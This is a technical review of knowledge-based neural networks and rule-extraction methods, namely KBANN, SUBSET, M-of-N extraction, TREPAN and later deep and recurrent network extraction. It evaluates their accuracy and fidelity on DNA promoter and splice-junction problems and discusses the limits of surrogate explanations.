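They could not directly test the starting weights alone, so they tested whether knowing which DNA positions matter was enough. They took a standard network with one hidden layer and connected it only to the input units that the rules mention, which left about a quarter of the usual connections. They then added the missing connections at random, 5% at a time. The network did worse than a fully connected one with no connections added, but better with 5% added. It did best with 15%, but was still significantly worse than KBANN.

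Towell and Shavlik conclude that KBANN needs both the structure and the weights. This inference is reasonable, but they reached it by eliminating the alternatives, and the second experiment tested the choice of inputs more than the weights. A structure with suitable weights is a network that contains the experts' patterns. For example, one unit responds to TTGACA at −36 and another to TATAAT at −13. Neither altered network contained those patterns, so the experiments don't show how much the patterns contributed before any training.

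### How much the promoter rules already contained

Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, answered that question without a neural network. He made two changes to the promoter rules. He removed the conformation requirement, which had weak biological support and which EITHER had also discarded. He then turned each contact pattern into an M-of-N rule, so that a sequence could miss a fixed number of its letters and still match. There was no training. The results on all 106 sequences were:

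| Letters that may be missing from each pattern | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with conformation required | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 78 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 44 | 0 |

Allowing two missing letters gives 93.4% accuracy. Ortega also tried all 388,800 ways of choosing a separate M for each of the eight contact patterns. The average accuracy was 76.5%, and the best twelve combinations classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly.

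The 93.4% is not directly comparable with KBANN's test results, because Ortega chose the number two by looking at all the data. He also ran a fair version, in which a program chose the number from training examples and then classified different sequences. It averaged 88.7% accuracy with ten training examples and 92.5% with 85, which matches KBANN's 7.5% error with 80 examples. A program that learned a single whole number thus did about as well as a network with thousands of adjustable weights. However, Ortega knew to remove conformation and use M-of-N rules partly because earlier work with KBANN and EITHER had suggested both changes.

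Other evidence agrees with his. Ortega describes a method by Koppel, Feldman and Segre that replaces AND, OR and NOT with arithmetic, so that each sequence receives a score for how nearly the rules prove it to be a promoter. Half the sequences in the set are promoters, so the method labels the highest-scoring half as promoters, and it is right 92.5% of the time. The promoter rules came from the conclusions of O'Neill's paper, yet his own filters classified 94 of the 106 sequences correctly and the rules only 53. Turning what he knew about promoters into strict conjunctions must have lost much of it.

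This helps explain why KBANN did so well. Its promoter rules list the right letters but require too many of them at once, and training can correct that by lowering the biases of a few units. *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* also concludes that a neural network is a more suitable representation for promoters than propositional logic. Symbolic programs can share this advantage, however. Baffes and Mooney added M-of-N rules to one from the EITHER family, and Ortega puts the accuracy of the systems in their comparison at around 93%.

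### Damaged and incomplete rules

Towell and Shavlik also tested how wrong the rules could be before they stopped helping. They damaged the promoter rules at random, a little more each time, then trained the resulting networks and compared them with a standard network.

Inverting conditions, so that a rule forbids a letter it should require, did the most harm. With 30% of the conditions inverted, KBANN did worse than a standard network. Adding irrelevant conditions did very little harm. Even with one added for every two original conditions, KBANN still did better than a standard network. This difference makes sense because training has to reduce a weight from 4 to about zero to remove an irrelevant condition, but has to move it from −4 to 4 to repair an inverted one.

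Deleting whole rules also hurt KBANN, which kept its advantage only while no more than about 10% of them were missing. Adding random rules made almost no difference, but this was a weak test because most of the added rules probably never applied to anything in the data. They had four conditions on average, and four random letters match only one sequence in 256. Towell and Shavlik conclude that a doubtful rule is worth including but a completely false one is not.

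That advice may depend on the kind of error the rules contain. Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN is most effective with rules that are too specific, and both of their rule sets happened to be of this kind. They call this "serendipitous", noting that neither they nor the person who wrote the rules knew about the property at the time. Still, the two problems provide little evidence of how KBANN would perform with rules that accept too much. Opitz and Shavlik later listed other applications, including protein folding, control of a chemical plant and monitoring of heart patients, in which KBANN outperformed standard networks when examples were few. These results make it less likely that the benefit was limited to DNA.

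Missing rules are harmful because KBANN does not add hidden units during training. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik showed this with a small artificial rule set. They compiled all but one of the rules and trained the network on every possible example of the complete set, but it still could not fully learn the target. They wrote two programs that change the network's structure. The earlier one, TopGen, adds units where a trained network appears to be making errors. REGENT uses a genetic algorithm to search a wider range of structures.

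Notes from the University of Wisconsin report results on a larger promoter set with an expanded set of rules. On 234 promoters and 702 non-promoters, KBANN made 59 errors, TopGen 49 and REGENT 39. ADDEMUP, which combines several networks, made 28. On the full set of 5,155 sequences, KBANN was right 97.69% of the time, but labeling every sequence a non-promoter would score 95.5%, because only 234 are promoters. The non-promoters again come from a single source, a stretch of 4,977 letters from the virus lambda.

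## Reading rules from the weights: SUBSET and M-of-N extraction

Training leaves a promoter network's knowledge spread over about 3,000 weighted connections. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik compare two decompositional methods for turning such a network back into rules. The baseline, SUBSET, is their version of an approach that several researchers had already used, while M-of-N extraction is their own algorithm. Both methods examine one unit at a time to find which combinations of inputs activate it.

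### Two assumptions about the trained network

The methods assume, first, that every unit in the trained network is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A connection then delivers either its whole weight or nothing, and a unit with bias $b$ is active exactly when

$$\sum_{j\,\text{active}} w_j > b.$$

When units output values close to 0 or 1, we can find a unit's rules by adding up its incoming weights. A newly compiled network does not meet this condition, since a satisfied conjunction outputs only 0.88 when the weights are 4. Multiplying the net input by 5 makes the logistic curve steeper and raises that output to 0.99995. However, the extracted rules then describe the steepened network, which may not answer exactly as the original did.

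The second assumption, which neither method checks, is that training does not significantly change what a unit means, so its original name still fits the extracted rule. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were "usually" quite stable in the networks they examined, but they cite work by Sutton suggesting this may not hold in general.

### SUBSET

SUBSET searches each unit's incoming connections for sets whose weights exceed the bias. Suppose the unit for A has connections of weight 4 from B, C and D, a connection of weight −4 from E, and a bias of 6. The search begins with the positive connections. One alone contributes 4, which is too little. Any two contribute 8, which is enough, and all three contribute 12. For each of these sets, SUBSET then checks whether negative connections could pull the sum back below the bias. E would reduce 8 to 4, so every pair needs the extra condition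 that E is false. It would reduce 12 only to 8, so the set of three needs no such condition. The result is four rules:

```
A :- B, C, not E.
A :- B, D, not E.
A :- C, D, not E.
A :- B, C, D.
```

This is easy with four connections. But a unit at the lowest level of the promoter network has connections from all 228 inputs, which gives 2^228 subsets, a number with 69 digits. A faster search would not fully solve the problem because, as Shavlik notes, methods of this kind may need exponentially many rules to describe a single unit.

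Every practical version therefore limits the search. Saito and Nakano, who extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for just one of their 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of sets instead of the length of rules, because some of the experts' rules are long. Their program returns at most $\beta_p$ positive sets for each unit and at most $\beta_n$ negative sets for each positive one, which allows up to $\beta_p(1+\beta_n)$ rules per unit. They chose limits that gave about 300 rules for each DNA problem, and accepted that a closer copy of the network would need many more.

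The rules are also repetitive. The four rules for A amount to a single condition, that at least three of {B, C, D, not E} hold. Rules extracted from real networks had the same repetition. In one set of promoter rules, SUBSET produced three intermediate conclusions for minus-35 and then three rules that each combined a different two of them, which is equivalent to "2 of 3". Towell and Shavlik noticed such patterns repeatedly and designed their own algorithm to look for them directly.

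### The six steps of M-of-N extraction

The M-of-N algorithm works because connections with equal weights are interchangeable. If ten inputs all have weight 4, it only matters how many of them are active. Their sum has 11 possible values, while SUBSET would have to consider 1,024 subsets. Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so the first two steps make them equal.

1. Cluster. Each incoming weight of a unit starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters and stops when no two are closer than 0.25.
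2. Average. Every weight in a cluster takes the cluster's average value.
3. Eliminate. The program removes clusters that do not affect whether the unit is active. It first uses arithmetic to find clusters that could never make a difference. It then runs the training examples through the network, setting each cluster's contribution to zero in turn, and removes any cluster whose absence never switches the unit on or off.
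4. Re-optimise the biases. The earlier steps may have changed when a unit is active. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the biases with backpropagation, using a logistic curve at least five times as steep as usual.
5. Extract. Each unit becomes one rule, which holds when a weighted count of its true conditions exceeds a threshold.
6. Simplify. Where possible, the program replaces the weights and threshold with plain M-of-N conditions.

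Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps with a unit Z that has seven inputs. After clustering and averaging, the connections from A, C and F have weight 6.1, and those from B, D, E and G have weight 1.1. The four light connections can add anything from 0 to 4.4, which gives these ranges:

| Active among A, C, F | Lowest sum | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.4 |
| one | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| two | 12.2 | 16.6 |
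| all three | 18.3 | 22.7 |

Shavlik gives this unit a bias of 11. With one heavy input active, the sum cannot exceed 10.5, even if all four light inputs are active. With two heavy inputs active, the sum is at least 12.2. The light inputs therefore never change the outcome, so step 3 removes them, and the rule is "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}". In an earlier conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik draw the same unit with a threshold of 10.9, which gives the same rule.

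The rule depends on the bias falling between 10.5 and 12.2. If the bias were 10, one heavy input with all four light ones would activate the unit. If it were 12.5, two heavy inputs would activate the unit only with at least one light one. In either case, step 3 could not remove the light cluster, even though its total of 4.4 is far below both biases.

These gaps exist only because the light connections together weigh less than one heavy connection. Six light connections instead of four would add up to 6.6, so the ranges in the table would overlap and the light cluster would matter whatever the bias. Units in the DNA networks have many more small weights than that, which is probably why the arithmetic test is often not enough and the program also needs the test based on training examples. This second test is riskier because a cluster that made no difference to any training example may still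 matter for a new sequence.

Step 6 can turn one weighted rule into several plain ones. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10, four conditions {B, C, D, E} worth 5.1 each, and three conditions {X, Y, Z} worth 3.5 each. Passing the threshold takes two conditions from the first group (10.2), one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). The program writes one plain rule for each combination. If a unit would need more than five plain rules, the program leaves its rule in weighted form.

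Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time of M-of-N extraction grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, compared with exponential growth for SUBSET. They cannot give an exact figure because step 4 uses backpropagation. That step is quick in practice, since few connections remain by then and only the biases change.

### Accuracy on the DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik tested the extracted rules with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on both DNA problems. The comparison included SUBSET, the networks themselves and three symbolic programs (EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS). C4.5, a successor to ID3, builds decision trees from examples alone and converts them into rules. LINUS gives C4.5 extra yes/no features that record which of the experts' conclusions hold for each example.

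On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than those of every other method, with at least 99% confidence, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. The other four methods were about equal. EITHER and SUBSET had similar test results, but EITHER's rules classified every training example correctly, while SUBSET's were only slightly more accurate on the training examples than on new sequences. LINUS did no better than C4.5, so access to the experts' conclusions did not help it. Towell and Shavlik did not run EITHER themselves and took its figures from a thesis by one of its designers.

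On the splice-junction problem, M-of-N, C4.5, LINUS and the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, and only SUBSET was clearly worse. (EITHER could not run on this problem.) Compiling, training and extracting therefore improved accuracy over the symbolic programs on only one of the two problems. On splice-junction, C4.5 also produced readable rules without a domain theory, a neural network or an extraction step.

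Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for the advantage on promoters. The first, mentioned earlier, is that a network can correct rules in small steps. The second is that M-of-N rules suit the biology. A protein attaches to a promoter through bonds at several sites, and only some of those bonds need to form. They reject the idea that M-of-N rules are more expressive, because any such rule can be rewritten as ordinary conjunctions. This is true in principle, but a program that edits conjunctions one at a time is unlikely to arrive at the 210 that make up a "6 of 10" rule.

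A symbolic program that can edit M-of-N rules directly helps to separate the two explanations. *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) describes NEITHER, a successor to EITHER that Baffes and Mooney built to make such edits. NEITHER is in the group of systems that Ortega placed at around 93% accuracy on promoters. Together with Ortega's own result from adjusting a single number, this suggests that the form of the rules mattered more than the small steps.

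### How faithfully the rules copy the network

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, and reported separately how often the rules agreed with the network when it was right and when it was wrong:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
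| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

M-of-N does better on the overall figures, but the last column shows a serious limitation. When a promoter network made a mistake, the M-of-N rules made the same mistake only one time in ten. Since there are only two possible answers, the rules were right the other nine times. This is welcome if the aim is a good classifier, but a biologist who wants to know why the network rejected a real promoter will usually find that the extracted rules accept it, so they cannot explain the error. This problem has little effect on the overall figures because the networks made few mistakes on these examples, only a few per cent as implied by the other three rows of the table.

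The algorithm's design probably contributes to this. Step 4 retrains the biases on the labelled examples, which moves the rules towards the correct answers rather than the network's. Towell and Shavlik describe the elimination test similarly, as removing groups of connections as long as the training examples remain correctly classified. SUBSET uses no labels, and its rules reproduce more of the network's mistakes on both problems, though still fewer than half.

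The agreement figures come from the training examples, which steps 3 and 4 had already used, so agreement on new sequences could be lower. The first row of the table also contains an error. Overall agreement is a weighted average of the two rates beside it, so it must lie between 10% and 98%, but the table gives 99%, and ordinary rounding does not explain the difference. The error may be small, but it makes the exact value of 10% less certain too.

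### The extracted promoter rules

Towell and Shavlik also trained a network on all 106 promoter examples and published the rules they extracted from it. There are nine, compared with the experts' 14. The rule at the top is now

```
promoter :- minus-10, minus-35.
```

Conformation and its four rules have disappeared. EITHER also dropped these rules and LINUS rarely used them, which Towell and Shavlik take as evidence that conformation matters less than biologists had thought. Because the programs agree, one algorithm's quirks are unlikely to be responsible. But they all learned from the same small set of sequences, so their agreement shows only that those sequences can be classified without conformation.

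One of the four rules for minus-10 reads as follows, with asterisks for positions where any letter will do:

```
minus-10 :- 2 of @-14 '**CA***T' and not 1 of @-14 '**RB***S'.
```

R stands for A or G, B for any letter except A, and S for C or G. The rule requires at least two of the three letters in the first pattern and forbids every letter in the second. The second pattern therefore leaves only A at position −11, C or T at position −12, and A or T at position −7. The A counts as one of the two required matches, so a sequence also needs at least one of C at −12 and T at −7. Starting at position −12, the rule accepts exactly three patterns, `TA***T`, `CA***T` and `CA***A`. The first is one of the experts' original rules, and training added the other two.

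Five of the nine rules are harder to read because they keep their weights. In one, four letters are worth 3.0 each, two others are worth 1.8 each, and the total must exceed 10. This requires all four letters of the first group, or three of them and at least one of the second. A biologist could check this version of the rule against known promoters, but has to derive it first. Other rules also subtract points for certain letters. Like the units, these rules are still weighted sums with a threshold, but they have far fewer terms.

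Towell and Shavlik nevertheless claim that the rules are "human comprehensible". They support the claim mainly by counting:

- SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions.
- M-of-N extraction gave fewer rules than the experts had written for each problem, with about the same total number of conditions.

The comparison with SUBSET is convincing. When Towell and Shavlik shortened SUBSET's promoter rules enough to print them, about three dozen remained, and these misclassified a quarter of the examples. But the M-of-N rules were counted before step 6, which can split one rule into several, and weighted conditions are harder to follow than unweighted ones. On average, the M-of-N rules also had slightly more conditions each than SUBSET's, and more negated ones. Towell and Shavlik call the promoter rules "somewhat murky",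 but point out that biologists already use something similar, the weight matrix, which scores a sequence by adding up a value for each letter at each position. The rules are easier to study than 3,000 connections, but Towell and Shavlik did not ask biologists to use them, so whether an expert would find them clear remained untested.

### Why rules can be more accurate than their network

In his thesis, Towell reports being surprised that the extracted rules often classified new examples better than the networks they came from. The likely reason is overfitting. A network with thousands of weights can fit accidental features of its training examples, and many of these features are stored in small weights. M-of-N extraction removes most of the small weights and forces the remaining weights to share a few values, which removes much of what the network learned from those accidental features.

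The best evidence for this comes from a change in the training procedure. In the first tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both problems. Towell and Shavlik then modified the training to reduce overfitting. The networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant on either problem. This supports their explanation but weakens the original finding, because the rules significantly outperformed only the overfitted networks.

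The rules also performed almost as well on new examples as on the training examples, while the networks had a larger gap. SUBSET's rules had a small gap too but were poor on both sets, so a small gap alone does not show that rules are good. Researchers had likewise found that pruning a network, which means deleting unneeded connections after training, can raise its accuracy on new examples. Towell and Shavlik did not test how much of the benefit came from removing connections and how much from retraining the biases.

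### Limits of the method

Towell and Shavlik list several limits of the method. They had tested it on only two real problems, both involving DNA, where "enough of these letters" is a natural kind of rule. In both cases the experts' rules were also too strict, which suits KBANN. They suggest that the program should at least flag an extracted rule for review when training has substantially changed the unit's meaning. Such changes are most likely when the domain theory lacks a concept the task requires, because the network then adapts an existing unit to represent it.

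Adding hidden units lets a network represent concepts missing from its original rules, but it also makes rules harder to extract. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added units to the splice-junction network, each connected to a stretch of 20 letters. These units had no names, so the extracted rules could identify them only by the stretch they covered. Some had negative biases that produced rules full of double negatives. The researchers removed the double negatives by reversing the signs of the weights. The added units also did not always settle near 0 or 1, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen the units' logistic curves gradually during training.

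Both the network and its extracted rules became more accurate with the added units, and one new rule picked out the letters CAG immediately before an exon/intron boundary. About two thirds of the conditions in a typical set of new rules appeared in at least seven of the ten cross-validation runs. This is encouraging, although any two runs shared most of their training examples.

M-of-N extraction is limited most by its need for a compiled network. KBANN starts with weights of 4, −4 and almost zero, and training usually leaves them in loose groups that the clustering step can find. An ordinary network's weights start as small random numbers and may not form such groups. Averaging them could change what the units compute, and the extracted rules would then not describe the trained network accurately.

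## Treating the network as an oracle: TREPAN and extraction from deep networks

M-of-N extraction works best on compiled networks, whose weights tend to stay in groups. In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik removed this dependence by ignoring the weights. Their program, TREPAN, runs a trained network on many inputs, records the outputs, and builds a decision tree that reproduces them. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) describes a refined version and tests it on more problems.

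A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests. The input starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that matches each test's result until it reaches a leaf, which gives its class.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN resembles ordinary tree-learning programs such as C4.5, but it learns from the network's answers instead of the correct ones. It can also query the network on any input. Learning theorists call a source of answers like this an oracle.

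1. Label the examples. TREPAN runs the network on its training examples and replaces each correct label with the network's answer. If the network misclassifies a promoter, TREPAN treats that sequence as a non-promoter from then on.
2. Generate more inputs. Each test divides the examples, so an ordinary program has very few left near the bottom of the tree. When too few examples reach a node, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests above it and runs the network on them. The minimum per node was 1,000 inputs in the paper and 10,000 in the thesis.
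3. Choose a test. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. It adds one condition at a time and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. For example, "2 of {A, B}" can become "2 of {A, B, C}" or "3 of {A, B, C}".
4. Expand the most promising node. For every node $n$ that it could still split, TREPAN calculates
$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$
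where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. It splits the node with the highest value.
5. Stop. A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that almost all inputs reaching it belong to one class. By the thesis's formula, 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do requires 52 inputs without an exception. The user also limits the size of the whole tree, to 15 tests in the paper and 31 in the thesis.

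Suppose a network assesses loan applications from three yes/no features. It approves applicants with a steady income, unless they have been bankrupt, and rejects everyone else, unless they have a guarantor. Half of the applicants have a steady income, 30% have a guarantor and 10% have been bankrupt, and these features are independent. To keep the tree simple, each test uses one feature.

Steady income separates the two answers best, so TREPAN tests it first. The tree now approves everyone with a steady income and rejects everyone else. Its answers differ from the network's for 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Each group contains half of the applicants, so $f$ is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. TREPAN therefore splits the second group next, using the guarantor feature.

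| Tests in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| none (approve everyone) | 60% |
| steady income | 80% |
| steady income; guarantor for those without it | 95% |
| the same, plus bankruptcy for those with a steady income | 100% |

If the user limits the tree to two tests, its fidelity is 95%, but it does not test for bankruptcy. Its fidelity among bankrupt applicants is only 50%, because it wrongly approves all those with a steady income. If 1% of applicants had been bankrupt instead of 10%, the same tree's overall fidelity would be 99.5%, but its fidelity among bankrupt applicants would still be 50%. TREPAN's formula makes such omissions likely, because a disagreement that affects few inputs has a low $f$ however serious it is.

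### Which inputs to generate

Fidelity also depends on how TREPAN generates the inputs it gives the network. Craven assumed that a small tree usually cannot match a network everywhere, so TREPAN concentrates on inputs that are likely to occur. It estimates how often each feature takes each value in the training data, then draws each feature's value separately. This ignores relationships between features, so a generated applicant could be 19 years old with 30 years of employment. TREPAN partly compensates by making new estimates at nodes where the training examples differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

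M-of-N tests make it harder to draw samples correctly. In Craven's example, an earlier test has limited $x_1$ to values between 0.4 and 1, all equally likely, and $x_2$ is true half the time. The next test requires either $x_1 < 0.6$ or $x_2$ to be true. TREPAN picks one of these conditions to enforce, with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, and draws the other feature without enforcing its condition. Both conditions then hold in 40% of TREPAN's draws, while the correct figure is 25%. This contradicts Craven's claim that the procedure gives the joint distribution of the features under the constraints. Drawing both features without enforcing either condition, then discarding samples that fail the test, would give the right proportions.

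Craven tested each part of TREPAN by removing it and repeating the extraction on six classification problems. Drawing every value with equal probability reduced fidelity considerably on three of them, most of all on diagnosing faults in telephone lines. Using no generated inputs reduced fidelity on three problems, but on the telephone problem it produced considerably better trees than the full program. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies between the telephone features, which make TREPAN's generated inputs misleading. The new estimates at lower nodes made almost no difference on any problem. Expanding the most promising node first also made almost no difference, but it lets the user stop at exactly the tree size they want.

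### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in a larger set of 468 sequences, recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from examples. The last column of the table is derived here from the figures in their paper. With only two classes, a tree and a network that are both wrong must agree, so the share of inputs on which both are wrong is half of (1 + fidelity − network accuracy − tree accuracy).

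| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors repeated by TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

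TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of the other two programs on all four problems, and the difference was significant on all except promoters. Training a network and then extracting a tree from it can therefore give a better tree than learning one directly from the data. But this probably holds only where the network is more accurate than the directly learned tree, and Craven says he chose the problems in his thesis because networks did better on them than tree-learning programs. Even so, on one of the six, predicting stress in English words, an improved version of ID2-of-3 was significantly more accurate than TREPAN.

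The last column shows how useful the trees are for explaining a network's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules repeated only about 10% of a promoter network's errors, while TREPAN's promoter trees repeated about 40%, which is still less than half. The comparison is rough because the networks and data differ, but the difference makes sense: TREPAN learns only from the network's answers, while M-of-N extraction retrains its biases on the correct answers. Two unrelated classifiers with the accuracies in the promoter row would agree on about 80% of sequences, so TREPAN's fidelity of 85.7% is only about six percentage points above that baseline.

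Craven and Shavlik also counted the tests in each tree and the conditions in those tests:

| Problem | TREPAN: tests | TREPAN: conditions | ID2-of-3: tests | ID2-of-3: conditions | C4.5: tests, with one condition each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 |
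| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 |

They argue that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as those of ordinary tree-learning programs. The protein-coding trees support this well, since they have less than a quarter as many conditions as C4.5's. The argument is weak for promoters. The trees in the paper have twice as many conditions as C4.5's, and those in the thesis, where the size limit was higher, average 105.5 conditions against C4.5's 7.0. That extra complexity raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which was not significant.

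### What extraction gains and loses by ignoring the weights

Because TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, Craven could apply it to sets of 20 compiled networks that jointly classified each fault in the telephone problem. The extracted trees had a fidelity of 89.3%. A decompositional method would have produced separate rules for the units of all 20 networks.

He also used networks that other researchers had trained without planning to extract rules. One of these, by Crites and Barto, controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building and chose whether a lift should stop at the next floor or continue. TREPAN produced a tree with four tests containing 14 conditions. The tree agreed with the network in 89% to 92% of situations, including those from two traffic patterns that TREPAN had not used. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network gave stopping and continuing almost the same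 value. Fidelity counts these harmless disagreements the same as the serious ones in the loan example.

The main loss is the intermediate conclusions. Craven's published promoter tree begins with a test that requires four of these ten conditions:

```
T at -36    T at -35    A at -33    A at -31    T at -14
A at -12    T at -12    A at -10    T at -10    T at -8
```

The first four letters belong to the experts' TTGACA pattern for minus-35, and most of the others fit patterns for minus-10. The experts required both sites, but this test can succeed on four letters from minus-35 alone. It also doesn't group the letters into two sites, even if the network still has a separate unit for each. Craven acknowledges that decompositional extraction may work better for compiled networks. He suggests combining the approaches, because training can leave much of a compiled network as hard to interpret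 as an ordinary one.

### The difficulty of finding and checking faithful rules

Better search methods cannot entirely remove the conflict between small size and high fidelity. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) was an early study of how hard extraction is. A basic result follows from the satisfiability problem, the problem of determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Any such formula can be compiled into a network of AND, OR and NOT units. The network always outputs 0 exactly when no combination makes the formula true, and only then is the smallest tree with perfect fidelity a single leaf labelled 0. A program that could always find the smallest faithful tree quickly would therefore solve the satisfiability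 problem quickly.

This argument concerns the worst case and perfect fidelity, so it does not rule out good approximations for particular networks. But some networks have no small set of ordinary conjunctive rules. Consider a network with 20 yes/no inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are true. It needs only 20 hidden units, where the kth unit tests whether at least k inputs are true and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. Changing any input reverses the answer, so a conjunctive rule must mention all 20 inputs and covers only one combination. Describing the network would take 524,288 such rules. If rules can contain M-of-N conditions, ten are enough, each of the form "at least 3 but not at least 4".

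Checking an extracted rule is also hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studies rules of the form "whenever the input satisfies one condition, the output satisfies another" for networks of ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm proves that deciding whether such rules hold for every input is co-NP-complete, both for conditions on single features and for M-of-N conditions. A single counterexample refutes a rule and can be checked quickly, but no known method can always establish quickly that no counterexample exists.

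The proof for ReLU networks builds a network from a formula so that the output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula can be made true. The rule to check is that the output stays below 1. This rule is as simple as possible, so the difficulty lies in the network. Wurm proves the same result for networks of step units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, but one part of that proof puts the hard formula into the rule's condition, so that part has little bearing on short rules.

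Craven and Shavlik describe a method for verifying extracted rules that Thrun developed in 1995, although Wurm, writing later, knows of no previous attempt. The method, validity interval analysis, starts with a range of possible values for some of a network's units and works out which ranges remain possible for the others. If a rule's conditions leave no possible value that contradicts its conclusion, the rule holds for every input that meets those conditions. Craven points out that the method may be able to verify only rules that are narrower than necessary. TREPAN instead estimates fidelity from samples, which is quick but cannot guarantee that a rule has no exceptions.

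### Deep and recurrent networks

Networks with several hidden layers revived interest in decompositional extraction. DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, works backwards from the output. It uses C4.5 to derive rules that describe the network's output in terms of the last hidden layer, then describes each condition in those rules in terms of the layer below, and continues until it reaches the inputs. It then substitutes the lower rules into the higher ones.

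Substitution can greatly increase the number of rules. If every rule has three conditions, and five rules in the layer below can establish each condition, one rule at the top becomes 5³ = 125 rules with up to nine conditions each. Substituting through another layer turns each of those 125 rules into as many as 5⁹, or about two million. DeepRED can remove redundant rules, but this growth limits how deep a network it can handle.

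ECLAIRE, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), avoids this chain of substitutions. It learns rules that connect each hidden layer directly to the network's answer, then learns to predict from the inputs alone when the conditions of those rules hold. Because it needs only one substitution per layer, its running time grows polynomially. However, the final rules go straight from inputs to answers, as TREPAN's do. Both DeepRED and ECLAIRE learn their rules from recorded activations, so their fidelity also depends on which inputs the researcher uses. They are most useful when each input means something on its own, such as a patient's age. A rule about the brightness of single pixels would explain little even if it matched the network perfectly. A later section covers attempts to recover short programs from transformers.

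Recurrent networks process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The natural way to describe such a network is as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the symbol it reads. Researchers had studied how to extract automata from recurrent networks in depth by 1996, but Craven judged that this had not yet succeeded on real-world problems.

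Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted automata with Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the target language, and running the network gives the result. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is entirely correct and, if it is not, returns a string that it misclassifies. Running the network cannot settle this directly, so Weiss and colleagues divided the network's internal states into regions, which gives a rough automaton, and compared that with the proposed one. If the two disagree on a string, running the network shows which is wrong. The program then corrects the proposed automaton or divides the regions more finely.

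This search looks for disagreements directly rather than relying on a random sample to contain them. It found strings misclassified by networks that had classified every test string correctly. In the loan example, a similar search would look for applicants on whom the tree and the network differ, and could find the bankrupt ones however rare they were. The search still offers no guarantee, because the rough automaton may make the same mistake as the proposed one.

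### Whether an imperfect copy explains the network

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not rely on such copies, called surrogates, for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that doesn't match the network exactly misrepresents it on some inputs, and users may not know which ones. If the match were exact, nobody would need the network. Rudin recommends training an interpretable model from the start.

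A user can run the surrogate and the network together and discard the explanation whenever their answers differ, but the explanation can still be wrong when the answers agree. In the loan example, 45% of applicants have a steady income and have never been bankrupt. The tree with two tests and the network both approve them, but the tree's explanation mentions only income. An applicant who trusted this explanation would wrongly expect the network to approve them even after a bankruptcy.

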